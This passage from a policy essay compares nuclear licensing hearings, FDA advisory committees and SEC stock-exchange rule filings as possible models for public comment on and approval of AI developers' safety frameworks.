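The group must first prove standing, which means showing that the licence could harm its members personally. Licensing boards have usually accepted people who live within about 50 miles of a reactor. In a 1978 dispute in the NRC archives, a group faced the objection that its nearest member lived about 65 miles away. Distance would be a poor test for AI, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could harm people anywhere. A standing rule might therefore let in everybody or nobody.

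The group must also submit at least one "contention", a specific objection to the application. For example, it could say that the company used an outdated estimate of the river's highest level, and support this with documents or an expert's opinion. A general claim that nuclear power is dangerous wouldn't be enough. The group must also show that its objection could affect the NRC's decision. Under the 2026 rules, it must name the legal requirement at issue and say whether the application omits something or deals with it inadequately, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

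The courts have supported these limits. *BPI v. Atomic Energy Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974) describes a ruling that the NRC's predecessor could require people to show more than an affected interest before letting them intervene. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (Justia), a court held that the Commission, not the objector, decides what a proceeding is about. The judges feared that cases would otherwise become "virtually interminable".

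The company and the NRC's staff usually have 25 days to answer a contention, and the group then has seven days to reply. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board then decides whether to admit the contention. Hansell's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a 1982 guide for "intervenors" (outsiders who join as parties), explains that the board has three members, one qualified to run such cases and two with technical qualifications. If the board admits the contention, the parties submit their evidence, mostly in writing, and the board can also hold oral sessions. The board's decision normally takes effect at once, even if the losing side appeals to the NRC's five commissioners.

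After that, only a party to the proceeding can go to a federal appeals court. The Supreme Court confirmed this by six votes to three in June 2025, in a case about a private nuclear waste storage site, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025). Some of the challengers had tried to join the NRC's proceeding and failed. Others had only commented on the environmental review and written to the Commission. The Court held that none of them could challenge the licence, because the statute lets only a "party" sue. If Congress created a comment stage for AI frameworks, it would need to say whether commenters could go to court. Otherwise, commenters might be unable to enforce a regulator's duty to respond to them.

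### The hearing without an opponent

The law also requires the NRC to hold a hearing on certain applications, including those for permits to build a reactor, even when nobody objects. The NRC calls this the mandatory or uncontested hearing. JD Supra's *NRC Streamlines Mandatory Hearing* explains that until recently only the applicant and the NRC's staff, not the public, took part, after the staff had finished reviewing the application. The commissioners usually presided. They sent written questions, heard sworn witnesses and decided whether the staff's review was adequate.

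An NRC task force recommended in 2007 that Congress abolish the uncontested mandatory hearing. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the task force reasoned that the NRC, unlike its predecessor, didn't promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and that newer laws on public records and environmental review had made the agency's work more open to the public. Congress kept the requirement. The NRC then reduced the hearing for reactors to an exchange of documents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves simplified mandatory hearings*.

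In June 2026 the NRC changed the purpose of its mandatory hearing. The hearing will now take place about 30 days after the NRC accepts an application, according to American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026), and the agency wants it to focus on public engagement. PolicyRisk's *NRC Mandates Hearings for All Reactor Licenses* describes a session near the proposed site with up to three hours for public comment, enough for 36 speakers if each uses the full five minutes allowed, followed by two more weeks for written comments.

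People can speak at such a meeting without a lawyer or an admissible contention, and a regulator could easily copy it for AI frameworks. It is more useful for pointing out a problem the staff haven't thought of than for disputing their conclusions, because they won't have reached any yet. The NRC has also given up a last check on its staff's finished work. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) reports that the Commission no longer thinks a formal confirmation necessary.

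### Faults that intervenors found

Hansell thought that intervenors had their main effect before the hearing began, because staff members who expected cross-examination reviewed the application more carefully. This is plausible but would be very hard to measure, since any fault the staff caught for this reason would appear in the record as their own discovery.

He also gives two examples of faults that intervenors themselves brought to light. A fire that started in the room where electrical cables came together had crippled the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama for months. The utility claimed that the design had two such rooms, one a backup, but intervenors established that there was only one. It is unclear whether they did so before or after the fire. At the Black Fox plant, planned for Oklahoma, intervenors drew attention to a draft arrangement for waste water. The original permit would have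 let the plant release radioactive material into a river three miles upstream from the water intake for a large suburb of Tulsa.

When Hansell wrote, the NRC had never refused a utility a licence for a nuclear plant. In January 1984 a licensing board did refuse one, for the Byron plant in Illinois, after local intervenors challenged the quality of the contractors' work. The refusal meant the company had to show that the work was sound, and the plant got its licence later that year after more inspections and another round of hearings.

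These examples show that outsiders can find serious problems in a highly technical application, but not how often they do. Hansell was writing for intervenors and clearly sympathised with them, so he had no reason to list the cases in which they wasted time. According to Hansell, however, the Commission at the time also thought intervenors helped complete the record and raised issues that might not otherwise come up.

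The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the most famous case. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required better emergency plans around reactors. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in planning, and New York State supported it. The utility finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion but never ran it commercially. The hearings lasted for years but didn't stop the plant. The NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, after the utility had agreed with the state to close it. Supporters of nuclear power think local politicians exploited the procedure to destroy a safe plant. Opponents think the plant had a real fault, since Long Island has few roads out and the utility had chosen the site before anyone had worked out how people would leave.

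### Delay and cost

Contested hearings "often took years to complete", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), which republished the NRC's announcement. They didn't necessarily delay reactors by years, because a two-year hearing held during a three-year technical review needn't add any time.

The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the proposal that led to the new rules, explains that under the old procedure, evidentiary hearings generally began only after the staff had finished their review. A board might admit the flood contention early but not hear evidence about it until the end of the review, when each extra month could hold up the licence. The NRC's non-binding schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase, but on average it took substantially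 longer. The NRC could have avoided some of this delay by hearing the evidence sooner.

Many cases never reached that phase. Over the past 20 years, according to the NRC (2026), boards granted a hearing in 60 per cent of the proceedings in which someone asked for one. They rejected most individual contentions. The NRC has granted eight combined licences, which allow a company both to build and to operate a plant, for large reactors. It held evidentiary hearings on four of them. (This count leaves out the applications that never succeeded.)

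Government bodies disagreed in the early 1980s about what was delaying nuclear plants. In 1981, a House committee blamed the difficulty of managing a complex technology, trouble raising money, and "plain old mistakes by utility management". An Energy Department task force later reached nearly the opposite conclusion, blaming vague contentions, boards that allowed too much cross-examination, and NRC staff members who helped intervenors write their objections. Hansell cites both reports and agrees with the committee. Neither report, by his account, estimates what share of the delay hearings caused, and both concern plants that companies ordered half a century ago.

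More recent evidence also suggests that the NRC could save time outside hearings. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) found that the agency had shortened its schedules for reviewing construction permits by up to eight months without changing its regulations. It did so through parallel reviews, better management and changes in how it worked with its expert advisers.

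The expense is easier to estimate. The NRC calculated what an average proceeding with a hearing request would cost under the old rules. Multiplying its figures for hours and hourly rates gives these amounts:

| Participant | Hours per proceeding | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3,925 | $459 | $1.80 million |
| NRC judges and their staff | 4,700 | $158 | $0.74 million |
| NRC technical and legal staff | 4,150 | $158 | $0.66 million |
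| Petitioners | 1,950 | $296 | $0.58 million |

The NRC has no data on what applicants and petitioners spend, so those two rows are rough estimates. The total of about $3.8 million is small compared with the cost of a large reactor, but more than half a million dollars is a lot for a local group. That average includes cases in which the board turned the group away at the start.

The NRC could have reduced this burden by paying intervenors who lacked the money to take part. In November 1974 its predecessor tentatively concluded that it could make such payments, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*. The Comptroller General, who heads the federal government's audit office, agreed that the NRC could do so if it needed the intervenors to reach a decision. The NRC decided against paying them, according to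 Environmental Law Reporter's *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings*. By contrast, a Californian group that contributes to a decision about wildfire costs may be reimbursed.

### Changes that take effect before a hearing

A reactor runs for decades, and its owner often needs to amend the licence. If every amendment had to wait for a hearing, one objector could delay minor changes for months. The NRC's way of avoiding such delays came out of the clean-up at Three Mile Island. In 1980 the agency let the operator release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor building. Steven Sholly and others had asked for a hearing, but the NRC went ahead without one because it had found that the release posed no significant hazard. A federal appeals court ruled in *Sholly v. NRC* that the agency should have held the hearing first.

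Congress changed the law in January 1983. Under what people still call the Sholly rule, the NRC can put an amendment into effect while a hearing request is pending if it finds that the amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration". To make that finding, it must conclude that the amendment would not:

- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident that the NRC has already evaluated;
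- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident;
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

The NRC publishes its proposed finding and normally takes comments for 30 days. A person with standing can still ask for a hearing, but it may take place after the amendment takes effect. The NRC handles so many of these amendments that it generally publishes the notices in monthly batches. Opponents challenge only a few of the amendments.

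One objection to the rule is that the staff who want to process an amendment also decide whether it is significant. An opponent can't appeal that finding within the NRC, though the commissioners can choose to review it. A later hearing may also come too late to be useful. In Sholly's case, for example, the krypton had dispersed before the court ruled in his favour.

Still, this treats changes more carefully than the FRONTIER Act, which would let an AI developer make any material change at once and explain it up to 30 days later. A regulator could let a developer add a safeguard or correct an error immediately, but require public comment before the developer loosens a capability threshold. The three tests would need rewriting for AI. One test, for example, might be whether a change would let a company release a model that the old framework would have held back. The sorting should also account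 for irreversible actions, because a company that releases a model's weights can't get them back if the public later finds a flaw in the new threshold.

### Supervised access to protected information

Some of the evidence in a reactor case could help a saboteur or a competitor. The NRC can show this material to a few outsiders under supervision, without publishing it. Under its long-standing procedure, someone who needs protected material to write a contention must ask for it, normally within 10 days of the hearing notice. The staff consider whether the person is likely to have standing and why they need it.

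The conditions for seeing confidential material depend on how dangerous it is. For a trade secret, the reader typically signs a non-disclosure agreement and obeys an order that limits what he may do with the document. "Safeguards information", such as details of how guards protect a plant, has stricter conditions. The reader must have a "need to know", meaning that he couldn't properly make his case without the information and has the technical knowledge to use it. He must also give his fingerprints and pass a background check that includes a search of FBI criminal records. If the material comes up at the hearing, the board closes that part to anyone without access. The losing side can challenge a decision to give or refuse access.

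Shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a licensing board gave opponents in a case about the McGuire and Catawba plants more time to file because security information wasn't available. The NRC cites this as an example of the "unavoidable and extreme" circumstances that justify an extension.

A similar arrangement could solve part of the secrecy problem with AI frameworks. A developer can't publish the tasks it uses to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but a cleared biologist working for a public interest group could read them and say whether they were too easy. She couldn't tell the public exactly what was wrong, and might not be able to tell the rest of her group. Other people would have to rely on her judgement, as they already rely on an auditor's. But the objectors would have chosen her, whereas the developer usually chooses the auditor.

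The NRC's regulations describe its policy on confidential documents as a balance between companies' competitive positions and "the right of the public to be fully apprised" of the reasons for its decisions, as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). Supervised access to these documents greatly helps the parties argue a case but does very little to inform the public of the reasons for a decision.

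### Deadlines from Congress and the president

Congress and President Trump have both told the NRC to decide faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 sets its main deadlines for applications to build an already approved design at or beside an existing reactor site. The NRC must finish its technical and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting such an application, complete any public hearings within two years, and decide within 25 months.

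Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor of any type and one year to decide whether an existing one may continue operating. These fixed deadlines, like those securities law sets for decisions on stock exchange rules, replace schedules that the NRC could miss. The order also required the NRC to streamline its hearings and to revise its regulations within 18 months, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*.

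The NRC started in November 2025 by removing a few procedural rules. It didn't invite comment because, it said, the changes didn't affect outsiders' substantive rights (NRC, 2025). Morgan Lewis noted that one change altered the section on confidential documents, which did seem to affect the public interest somewhat.

The NRC asked for comment on its main proposal in March 2026 but allowed only 30 days. The National Law Review describes the final version, published on November 3, as the most significant change to the NRC's procedure since 2004. It applies to cases the NRC announces from December 3. Boards must now begin hearing evidence as soon as practicable after they admit a contention, while the staff are still reviewing the application. The NRC expects most cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest to take less than six. It has kept the old standing requirement and the basic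 standard for admitting a contention.

The staff no longer have to assemble a file of relevant documents for the parties. The NRC argued in its proposal that most of these documents are already on its website. An experienced lawyer who knows what to look for can probably find them there, but a new group could easily miss something important.

The NRC seems to have softened the rule in response to comments. It had proposed that only lawyers could represent organisations, arguing that non-lawyers often misunderstood the procedure and submitted papers that the rules didn't allow. It dropped this proposal after receiving comments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). It also dropped a plan to make the parties argue the full merits of each contention before the board had decided whether to admit it.

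In its proposal, the NRC raised the possibility of replacing contentions with notice and comment. Anyone with standing could have submitted comments and received a decision on them without meeting the tests for a contention, but the NRC kept contentions in the final rule. For AI frameworks, the NRC's notice-and-comment option may be the better model because it would guarantee objectors an answer and require much less of them. Objectors would lose the chance to test the company's evidence before a board, so this option would work best if the regulator's own staff could see the evidence and were willing to challenge it.

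### Arguments over the new rules

The argument for the new rules is that they reduce waiting time without lowering the standard a reactor must meet. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said that they preserve public participation while making hearings more efficient. The agency's general counsel, Matt Pociask, told reporters that the contested hearing would never be what holds up a licensing decision, because it should finish no later than the staff's review. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), called the proposal a meaningful improvement at first glance but thought its success would depend on how the NRC carried it out.

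Holding the hearing during the review is a sensible change, and a comment period on an AI framework could likewise run during the regulator's review. But even the NRC's fastest hearings would be too slow for AI. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning about it. A hearing of nearly six months might be possible for a new framework, but the company would probably want to change the framework again before the hearing ended.

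The new rules seem likely to save only a modest amount of money. The NRC estimated that its proposal would cut total spending on hearings from about $56.7 million to $46.2 million a year, a saving of about $700,000 for each of 15 proceedings. The final rules may save a different amount because the agency dropped parts of the proposal.

Shorter deadlines also favor companies, which can put more lawyers and engineers on a case for three months, while a group that depends on volunteers and one outside expert often can't. The group may have to present its evidence before seeing the staff's safety findings. It can raise a new issue if those findings reveal one, but after a date that the NRC announces in advance, the issue has to meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record, because the NRC wants only critical issues to enter a case that late.

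The NRC is speeding up licensing while it loses experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, and the White House budget plan would cut nearly 200 more jobs. The NRC says it still reviews every application independently.

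It is also reducing the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established in 1957. Under a rule published on November 17, the committee would concentrate on safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy", and the Commission would no longer have to send it reactor licence renewal applications, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17. If it does take effect, local opponents who contest a renewal will often have to find a weakness in the application without a committee report to help them.

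## Drug approval: expert committees that meet in public

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale in the United States, takes advice from committees of outside experts. It is much easier for the public to take part in these committees' meetings than in a nuclear licensing hearing. Anyone can watch, send in comments or ask for a few minutes to speak, and the committee then votes on the FDA's questions. The FDA usually follows the committee's recommendation, but it doesn't have to. In 2021 it approved an Alzheimer's drug after ten of its 11 advisers had rejected the main evidence and the other was uncertain. It can also decide not to hold a meeting, and it held far fewer in 2021 than it had a decade earlier.

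### Who sits on a committee

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, each for a field such as cancer drugs or vaccines. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the two that review opioid painkillers. Each has 11 core voting members, ten with expertise in fields such as anaesthesia or drug safety and one who represents consumers. Each may also have an industry representative, who can't vote. Members serve for up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members who know about a particular disease. The agency normally asks the public for nominations, but the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can appoint members directly and remove them.

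Before a meeting, voting members declare investments, grants and other ties that might affect their judgement. The FDA can exclude a member with a conflict of interest, or grant a waiver if it needs that person's expertise. For 17 opioid meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations, and members sat out 15 times because of possible conflicts. It waived one financial conflict, for a member who owned stock in two competing firms. GAO criticised the agency for not telling the public how it decides such cases, more than 13 years after a law required it to publish guidance.

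An AI regulator would probably find this harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for, or own shares in, the companies that make them. Excluding all of them could leave a committee unable to understand the evidence.

### Papers, hearing and vote

The meeting on aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug, shows the usual steps. The FDA announced it in late September 2020 and held it online on November 6. According to Alzforum (2020), the agency planned to post background papers and recorded presentations by November 4. Written comments had to arrive by October 23 to reach the committee, but the FDA would consider any that arrived by November 5.

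An outsider might therefore have had to write to the committee 12 days before seeing the analysis it would discuss. A regulator that took comments on an AI framework could avoid this by publishing the evidence before the comment period starts.

At a meeting, the company and the FDA's staff present their views of the evidence, and committee members question them. Members of the public speak during a separate session, the open public hearing. The committee then discusses the FDA's questions and usually votes.

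Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that meetings can make public clinical trial results that would otherwise remain confidential. But trade secrets, such as the details of how a company makes the drug, and information that would identify patients stay confidential. The FDA may close part of a meeting to discuss such material, but it seldom closes a whole meeting. Of the 409 drug meetings from 2010 to 2021 that the researchers counted, only two were closed.

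Public meetings work well for drugs because a committee can usually judge whether a drug is safe and effective without knowing how it is made. With AI, the evidence itself may be secret, such as the tasks in a biological weapons test, so a committee would have to do more of its work in closed sessions, even if it published its conclusions.

### Who speaks at the public hearing

The public speakers at these hearings are not a representative sample of the public. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, studied 1,481 statements by public speakers at 161 drug meetings from 2015 to 2023. Their paper, *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*, reports that 82 per cent of speakers supported approval and 43 per cent disclosed a conflict of interest, typically money from a drug company to them or their organisation. The true figure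 for conflicts of interest may be higher because the FDA encourages speakers to disclose these ties but doesn't require it.

Financial conflicts of interest explain only part of this support. Speakers who had one were 11 per cent more likely to favour the drug than those who didn't, but among patients who had taken the drug and their relatives, 99 per cent were in favour. Many of these patients had taken it in a clinical trial, and those it helped presumably had more reason to come and speak than those who had dropped out. Public health advocates who didn't represent a particular disease were the only group that mostly opposed approval, and they gave just 13 per cent of the statements.

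An earlier study of cancer drug meetings, described in *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* (2016), found that about a third of 103 patient speakers reported financial ties to industry. Six spoke against a drug, and none of them had such ties. At the opioid meetings GAO reviewed, most speakers who made a disclosure said they had no financial interest, but several said the company had paid for their travel or asked them to speak. In 28 of the 137 presentations, the speaker did not say whether they had a financial interest.

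These patients still know things that a trial may not measure, such as what living with a side effect is like. The Mass General Brigham researchers want the FDA to make disclosure mandatory and seek out a wider range of speakers. An AI regulator could easily require disclosure too, but disclosure wouldn't correct the imbalance between people who already benefit from a product and people it might harm later.

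### How often the FDA follows the vote

Two large studies found that the FDA usually follows its committees, but they seem to differ on what happens when it doesn't. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), by researchers at New York University and Yale, covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22 per cent of cases. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA was stricter than the committee in 62 of these cases and more lenient in 21. In 12 of those 21, the committee had recommended safety measures, such as a new warning, that the FDA hadn't adopted within a year.

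Daval and colleagues looked only at drugs, from 2010 to 2021. FDA actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88 per cent. In their study, however, the typical disagreement was an approval after a negative vote. Much of the difference comes from how long the researchers waited, as their figures for new drugs show:

| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
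|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that the committee later replaced with another.)

After one year, the FDA had followed positive and negative votes about equally often. It later approved more drugs from both groups, which raised its agreement with positive votes and lowered its agreement with negative ones. The median wait for approved drugs was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. A negative vote therefore often delayed approval for a long time rather than preventing it.

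The FDA may have had good reasons for many of the late approvals, since companies could have produced new evidence by then. But it took only eight drugs back to the committee for a second vote. People who had objected to a rejected AI framework would similarly want to know whether the developer's revisions dealt with their objections.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the committees influence the FDA. Members may persuade the agency, or they may read the evidence the same way it does. The FDA might also organise a meeting to favour the decision it already wants. The 2019 study found no link between what public speakers said and whether the FDA departed from the vote. Neither that study nor the Mass General Brigham researchers tested whether speakers influence the committee itself.

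### Aducanumab

Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024), Biogen stopped both in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that the drug would fail. Six months later, Biogen said that the prediction was wrong and that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined more slowly. The difference over 18 months was 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. ENGAGE showed no benefit. About 35 per cent of high-dose patients across the two trials had brain swelling on scans, though most had no symptoms.

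The committee voted on four questions. The results of the first two come from Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020) and the others from Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, leaving ENGAGE aside, give strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
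| Does a smaller, earlier trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the main evidence? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Seven months later, on June 7, 2021, the FDA approved the drug on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that regulators expect to predict a real benefit. The surrogate endpoint here was a reduction in amyloid. The FDA gave Biogen up to nine years to complete a trial to confirm that the drug benefited patients.

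The committee had never considered whether removing amyloid was enough. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who had voted against the drug, wrote that this question "was specifically excluded from discussion", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Harvard Expert Quits FDA Panel as Biogen Drug Furor Grows*. He resigned from the committee, as did the neurologists Joel Perlmutter and David Knopman. Perlmutter objected that the FDA had approved the drug without consulting the committee again. Knopman had not been allowed to take part in the meeting or vote because he had publicly criticised the trial results. Excluding members for this reason protects impartiality, but it also removed an expert who had studied the evidence closely.

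Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, defended the approval by saying that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, in a statement quoted in WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer’s drug approval*. Patients had few alternatives, and the Alzheimer's Association campaigned for access to the drug. The theory behind it was also plausible. Lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, later slowed decline by 27 per cent in a large trial and won full approval in 2023. But some other treatments had removed amyloid without clearly helping patients. If the FDA had asked, the committee could have usefully debated whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients.

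Aducanumab sold badly, and several large health systems refused to offer it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials after a 30-day comment period that drew 131 comments. About 77 of them opposed coverage or wanted more evidence first. Biogen cut the price of $56,000 a year by nearly half, but sales improved little. The drug left the market in 2024, as *The many meanings of Alzheimer’s disease and why they matter* notes.

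The committee's public debate didn't stop the approval, and it's hard to measure how much it contributed to what happened next. Doctors might have rejected the drug anyway after reading the trial results. But they and the insurers had a detailed record of independent experts explaining their doubts, so they didn't have to rely on Biogen's account or the FDA's. The meeting revealed much less about the dealings between the company and the agency. An 18-month congressional investigation later found that the two had worked together unusually closely and that the FDA had failed to document some of their contacts properly.

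If a regulator wanted to approve an AI framework for reasons that outsiders hadn't had a chance to discuss, the law could require it to publish those reasons and take comments on them first. This would add time, but probably only when the regulator had changed its mind about something important.

### Fewer meetings, then a partial return

The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite earlier research that found more than half of new drugs went to a committee before approval in 2010, but only 6 per cent did in 2021. They suggest that the FDA may have become more selective or may rely more on its own reviewers, and that the pandemic may have contributed. Researchers have questioned whether the agency had stable, transparent criteria for choosing which drugs to send to committees, according to RAPS, a professional society for people in drug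 regulation.

The decline accelerated under the second Trump administration. In April 2025, Commissioner Marty Makary announced that the FDA would remove industry representatives from committees wherever the law allowed. In September, George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said he saw no need for meetings on individual drugs, because they duplicated the agency's reviews and took a tremendous amount of work. He partly retracted this and resigned in November. According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, the investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year, and the FDA went against the committee after three of them. That is 43 per cent, compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024, though seven meetings are too few to establish a trend.

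The FDA also tried a different format, the expert panel. It held two in the summer of 2025, on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone treatment for menopause, and critics called them one-sided. FDA officials say these panels don't come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It is unclear whether that law's openness rules would cover the expert panels in the FRONTIER Act.

The FDA's advisory committees resumed meeting on April 30, 2026, after a nine-month gap. Cancer experts voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7–1 for a new use of another. In *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, McKenzie reports that Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official who attended, said the members had become "fixated" on whether patients lived longer, although the trial behind the rejected drug was too small to show that. A well-qualified committee can still spend its time on a question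 the evidence wasn't meant to answer.

The FDA then held more meetings under an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, who wanted to use committees more, but it had trouble finding members. Shortly before two July meetings on cell and gene therapies, the relevant committee had only four standing members, and the FDA could wait until two days beforehand to name the rest, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*. The same month, another panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, a type of drug that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and his supporters promote. Fidler (2026) reported little substantial evidence that the four were safe or effective, in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. Before the meeting, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

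On September 30, FDA (2026) announced a national search for experts and consumer representatives for its advisory committees. Nominations for voting members received by November 30 get first consideration, according to Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026). The day after the announcement, Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported another change in the agency's leadership, so the policy on committees could change again.

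If an AI law let the regulator decide when to consult a committee, its use of the committee could likewise vary with each new director. The law could instead require a meeting for every new framework and every loosened capability threshold. It would also need to protect members from removal, since a director who disliked their advice could otherwise replace them.

### Drug approval as a model for AI

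Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum amount of testing and the government grants a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They think that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

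- It is hard to define the product. A drug has a fixed formula, while a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools after release.
- Regulators face deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial measures outcomes that researchers choose in advance, but nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do.
- The risks may spread. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a model could help one user harm many others.
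- Many different companies and people build, adapt and use a model, so no single applicant controls all of the risk.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They want governments to experiment, learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the testing of models, which could make some of these problems easier to manage.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites their paper, is more favourable. It calls for "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier AI and lists steps that should come first, three of them urgent. It also mentions that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Regulators can therefore approve products that contain AI. But a device that reads one kind of scan has a much narrower purpose than a frontier model, so its maker can test it on the job it will do.

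The product is easier to define if the regulator approves the safety framework instead of the model, because a framework is a text and the regulator can compare two versions line by line. The harms would still be uncertain. A committee could say that a threshold for biological risk looked too high, but it would have no equivalent of a large clinical trial to settle the argument.

Frontier AI can harm people who don't use it, which strengthens the case for hearing from the public and makes the FDA's usual audience a poor guide for AI. Patients can speak about a drug's benefits and side effects because they take it. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, and they can't know in advance that they should come to the meeting. Citeline's *Closing Thoughts On US FDA Advisory Committee Reforms* reports a speaker's complaint that the public has no alternative way to contribute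 to the FDA's decisions. An AI regulator could take written comments on every framework and use a committee for the technical disputes those comments raised.

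## Stock exchange rules: public comment under fixed deadlines

American stock exchanges write their own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish proposed changes for comment, and significant changes also need its approval. If the SEC misses the legal deadline for a decision, the change is treated as approved, so neither slow officials nor persistent critics can delay a rule forever. But most changes follow a faster procedure. They take effect as soon as the exchange files them, and the public can only comment afterwards.

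### Private rules under public review

An exchange's rules cover which companies may list their shares, what kinds of orders traders may place and what the exchange charges. In January 2026, for example, Nasdaq proposed a new requirement for companies to stay listed, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). The same procedure applies to clearing agencies, which complete trades, and to FINRA, which regulates brokers.

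Stock exchange rulemaking resembles approval of a safety framework, because a private company drafts rules for its own business and a public agency decides whether they are good enough. In both cases the company knows the subject best but may gain from lax rules. Tierney (2023), in *The stock exchange rulemaking firehose*, describes the concern that exchanges will put private interests ahead of the public's. But an exchange's rules also bind the firms that trade there, which have the money and motive to object, whereas a framework mainly binds the developer that wrote it.

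Tierney explains that an exchange must file not only changes to its rulebook but also any new policy, practice or interpretation that its existing rules don't "reasonably and fairly" imply. Under a similar requirement for AI, a developer would have to file a more lenient method of deciding whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, even if the threshold itself stayed the same.

### From filing to decision

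Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, sets the timetable. The exchange files its proposal with a short statement of the proposal's purpose. It must also describe the likely effect on competition and summarise any comments it has already received, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*. It must post the proposal on its website within two business days of filing.

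The SEC has 15 days from that posting to send a notice to the Federal Register. If it takes longer, the date of the website posting counts as the publication date, so the agency can't put off its deadlines by sitting on the notice. The remaining deadlines run from publication:

| Days after publication | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21 | The comment period usually ends |
| 30 | The SEC may approve the change from this point, or earlier if it publishes a good reason |
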